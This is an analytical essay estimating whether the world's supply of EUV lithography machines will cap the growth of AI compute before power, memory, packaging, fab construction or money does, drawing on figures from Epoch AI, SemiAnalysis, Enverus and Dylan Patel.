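Larger masks would let a High-NA machine print a full-size area in one scan. In September 2026, Samsung and TSMC joined Intel in agreeing to a technology change that could raise High-NA output by 40%, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). The change is probably a move to larger masks. Samsung and TSMC plan to adopt the machines over the next several years.

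High-NA machines still process too few wafers to change the total much. According to ASML, Intel had put just over a million wafers through its High-NA machines by September, including tests and research. Two Low-NA machines running at Patel's rate would process that many in a year. High-NA machines also break down or need servicing more often than mature ones, although Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high NA EUV to reach production grade availability* reports that ASML aims to fix this by the end of the year.

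Intel's first production use of High-NA shows one way the technology could help earlier. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel approved certain layers of its 18A node for both High-NA and standard EUV machines, and Intel says this let its existing machines produce more.

### An estimate from 2023

Before Patel, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) also used chip manufacturing to put a limit on AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including a massive increase in chip and power production. They gave that step a 46% chance, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

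They were mainly uncertain about how much computing such AI would need. They thought manufacturing would be easy if it took about 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if it took a billion.

By Patel's figures, 100,000 wafers at 20 EUV passes each, excluding memory, need 2 million passes, which would take three or four machines a year. A billion wafers need 20 billion passes, which would take a fleet of 755 machines about 45 years. From 2031 to 2043, the same fleet could process about 290 million wafers. Faster machines and continued growth at ASML might make a billion possible, but only if nearly all the world's EUV capacity went to AI for more than a decade.

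## Will EUV machines run short before something else does?

EUV capacity limits the growth of AI compute only if chipmakers run out of it before they run out of memory, packaging, factory space, power or money. The main shortage has changed almost every year since 2023, and it has not yet been EUV machines.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a training run (the computation that produces an AI model) could be by 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations), some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It also concluded that power would be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second.

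Epoch AI assumed that US data-centre power capacity would grow about 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. That left roughly 30 gigawatts for AI, of which one company might put 8 into a single training run spread over many sites. It identified packaging and HBM, not wafers, as the limits on chip supply. Based on manufacturers' planned expansions, it projected enough chips for training to match about 100 million Nvidia H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The central estimate could support a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

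The power estimate now looks far too low, since Patel expects the United States to add 20 gigawatts in 2026 alone. He points out that Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years. He doesn't expect energy to be the key bottleneck in a couple of years.

### From packaging to wafers

Epoch AI estimated that AI used about 12% of 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025, and it also estimated AI's share of HBM and CoWoS packaging. It used company revenues to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had sold, and added an allowance for Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then used die sizes, yields and memory per chip to calculate how much wafer, HBM and CoWoS supply those chips had used. For total supply, it divided TSMC's revenue by wafer prices, and used Micron's figures for the value of the HBM market and analysts' figures for CoWoS.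 It ran the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges and reported the median.

The four companies used over 90% of CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only an estimated 12% of wafers. The wafer estimate is probably a little low because it leaves out Google's and Amazon's inventories, but that can't explain the gap. AI companies had to wait for new capacity to get more packaging or HBM, whereas they could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, as Epoch AI notes.

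That was getting harder by March 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, put AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output at just under 60% for 2026 and 86% for 2027.

These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's 12%. Epoch AI counted all wafers from 3 to 5 nm in 2025, when most AI chips still used 5 nm variants and phones and PCs filled most of the 3 nm lines. SemiAnalysis counted only the 3 nm node in later years, as Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving to it, and included the CPUs and networking chips that go into AI servers. A shortage of 3 nm capacity doesn't show that there is a shortage of EUV machines.

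TSMC's immediate problem was a lack of cleanroom space. Its capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, and Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years. It was already running its 3 nm lines beyond their nominal capacity and moving some layers to other fabs. Memory makers were also short of cleanroom space. They stopped building fabs after losing money in 2023, and Patel expects no new ones of meaningful size until late 2027 or 2028, so until then they have no room for many more EUV machines.

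This may soon change. ASML said in October that demand would exceed its supply in 2027 and 2028, which suggests that chipmakers expect to have room for more machines than it can build.

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say the packaging shortage is easing, because TSMC can send work to outside packaging firms and Intel offers an alternative to CoWoS. Enverus, an energy analytics company, still considers packaging the main near-term bottleneck (Haubert, *The Binding Constraint*, 2026). SemiAnalysis has the better case, since TSMC has little reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer output can fill.

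### How spare capacity hides an EUV limit

AI can keep growing quickly for years on slowly growing EUV capacity, as long as it can take a larger share. In yearly multiples:

growth in AI compute = growth in EUV passes × growth in AI's share of passes × growth in compute per pass

"AI compute" here means the compute added each year, because EUV passes are used to make new chips. According to Epoch AI, it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

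Suppose EUV passes grow 22% a year, as they would if the number of machines rose from 275 to 755 over five years and their speed stayed the same. Suppose also that compute per pass grows 40% a year, which is only an illustrative figure. Together these give growth of 1.71-fold. AI's share has to supply the rest, so it must grow by a factor of 2.5 / 1.71, or about 1.46 a year. Starting from 12%, the time until AI needs every pass is

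ln(100 / 12) / ln(1.46) ≈ 5.6 years

In a projection starting from 2025, AI would need every EUV pass in the world by about 2031. New compute could then grow only 1.71-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and would take almost 16 months to double instead of nine. There would be no sign in the compute figures before then that the limit was close.

Better estimates of the two growth rates barely move the date, because the changes roughly cancel out. The 40% a year for compute per pass is probably too high. Compute per watt is a fair proxy for compute per pass if the number of passes per gigawatt stays steady. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast put growth in compute per watt at 28% a year for AI training chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies about 33% for OpenAI, whose computing power quadrupled each year while its power capacity tripled. The 22% for passes is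 probably too low, and allowing for faster machines, as in the earlier estimate of 295 gigawatts a year, raises it to about 30%.

AI's starting share matters more. Epoch AI's 12% covers processor wafers but not memory, which accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes in Patel's calculation. Haubert estimates that AI accounted for 20% to 25% of all EUV passes in 2025.

| AI's share in 2025 | Growth in passes | Growth in compute per pass | Years until AI needs every pass |
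|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 22% | 40% | 5.6 |
| 12% | 30% | 30% | 5.4 |
| 12% | 22% | 30% | 4.7 |
| 20–25% | 22% | 40% | 3.6–4.2 |
| 20–25% | 30% | 30% | 3.5–4.1 |

The higher starting share brings the date forward to about 2029, close to Patel's. AI also will not get every pass. If other products kept half of the passes, the time in the first row would fall from 5.6 years to 3.7, and the time in the fourth row would fall to about two years.

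Because other customers have already committed to most existing capacity, Enverus itself forecasts that AI's share will rise only to about 30% by 2030, with 25 gigawatts of AI chips produced that year (range 18 to 35). The output figure looks too low. The chips sold in 2025 probably drew at least 8 gigawatts, and if the current trend continues, annual output would pass 25 gigawatts in 2027.

If Enverus is right that other customers will keep their capacity, though, AI would depend on new EUV machines almost immediately. AI's share would grow only about 6% a year, and with the illustrative growth rates above, new AI compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

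Raw computing power is also an imperfect measure of the value of an EUV pass. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. But new chips also need more passes because they carry much more memory. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, to have about four times as much HBM, which requires more DRAM wafers.

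### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

Smartphones were due to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. According to Chiam and colleagues, giving a quarter of them to AI would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubin processors, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that quarter is enough for 2 gigawatts, and the whole amount for about 8. Shifting these wafers to AI would help for a year or so, but it can be done only once.

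Some of the shift also frees no EUV capacity, because phone makers are giving up 3 nm wafers partly because they are moving to 2 nm, where their chips still need EUV. AI's 86% share of 3 nm output in 2027 therefore overstates how much EUV capacity it will have taken from phones.

Memory has more capacity that could be diverted to AI, since consumer devices account for over half of demand, according to Patel. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs about three times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would yield only about a quarter more HBM. Ordinary DRAM prices have also risen so much that HBM is no longer clearly more profitable, and AI companies would have to pay more to persuade memory makers to switch.

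SemiAnalysis's own estimates of how far consumer demand will fall differ. The article's base case was a 10% to 15% drop in consumer shipments, which SemiAnalysis thought memory makers had already planned for. In his interview the same month, Patel said smartphone sales might fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

### Going back to 7 nm

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, proposed another way around the EUV limit: making AI chips at 7 nm, which chipmakers can do with DUV machines and multi-patterning. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and the much newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better chip design, which engineers could repeat at 7 nm. He guessed that the world has about as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm ones. Even if each 7 nm wafer delivered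 half as much as a 3 nm one, they might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

Dylan Patel agreed that this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but thought the threefold figure greatly understated how much worse old chips are. A large model runs on many chips at once; DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread one model over 160. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors let each chip do more of the work, so less data has to cross the slow links. In his example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips run two large Chinese models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips, although their arithmetic speeds differ only two- or threefold.

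His example partly supports the other side. Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing, so the 20-fold gain came mostly from design and networking. A new 7 nm chip could have some of those improvements, though he says it couldn't have others. Engineers could also join more dies in one package, as Huawei has done. Dylan Patel correctly replied that 3 nm chips can use the same packaging, but in an EUV shortage a 7 nm chip would only have to be worth the power and memory it used, even if it didn't match a 3 nm chip.

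Memory is probably the bigger obstacle. A 7 nm AI chip still needs HBM, which is already scarce, and most HBM still needs EUV. (Micron's HBM4 does not, so an AI chip made entirely without EUV is possible.)

Ordinary DRAM stores three to four times as many bits as HBM on the same wafer area, so using it would stretch the memory supply, but it transfers data much more slowly. An HBM4 stack sends 2,048 bits about 10 billion times a second, or roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DDR5 memory along the same length of chip edge sends at most about 0.13 terabytes a second, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that agents working unattended might not need fast chips, but Dylan Patel thinks few customers want a slower model, even if it is cheaper.

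3D DRAM is a more promising option for memory makers. It stacks memory cells vertically and should store far more bits per EUV pass. Memory makers expect it at the end of this decade or early in the next, and it will require extensive changes to their fabs.

### Slow factories

A 2025 argument by Epoch AI suggests that compute growth would slow even without a hard limit on any component. As AI companies spend more, they have to start further up the supply chain, where projects take longer:

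| What the company needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought directly | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A fab upgrade takes two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for equipment, largely from ASML, followed by installation and a gradual rise in output. Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the length of a project. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer projects slow growth. On its earlier trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for longer projects moves that to about 2035.

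Epoch AI lists several reasons why the delay could be shorter. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and investors may learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished product. Epoch AI thinks the effect could plausibly be half as large.

OpenAI's spending hasn't slowed. The 2025 argument was based on growth of about 2.2-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI, the company's president has testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. The argument applies better to fabs than to data centres. A chipmaker that decides in 2027 to buy more EUV machines will probably get little extra output from them before 2029.

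### Money

If all of the world's EUV capacity went to AI chips, it could support adding 200 gigawatts in a year. At Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $10 trillion, close to a tenth of current gross world product. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

The largest cloud companies are already near the limit of what they can pay for out of their own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of five of them was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Demand is strong for now. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the use of AI models seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. But AI companies will have to turn that demand into trillions of dollars of revenue, or money will run short well before AI uses every EUV pass.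 EUV capacity could still run short first if phones, PCs and other products kept a large part of it.

### Why training runs can outgrow total compute

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice the growth rate of new AI compute. Developers can keep this up for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips and by devoting more of their own chips to training.

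At the end of 2025, the leading AI developers had plenty of room to increase their share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% and grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI also found that the record size for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

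In 2025, Epoch AI thought developers could sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for another one to two years by shifting more of their chips to training. Once they have no more chips to shift, the trend can't last much longer. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2025, and five more years of fivefold growth would bring the largest training run to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is nearly twice what the chip supply could support under Epoch AI's central forecast from 2024.

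Once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's AI compute, training compute can grow only about as fast as the total, apart from gains from longer training runs. If AI's share of EUV passes also reaches its limit at around the same time, growth in the total will be slowing too. The change would be more gradual because each year's new chips add to those already running. Epoch AI notes that the world's stock of AI compute would keep rising for years even if spending stopped growing.
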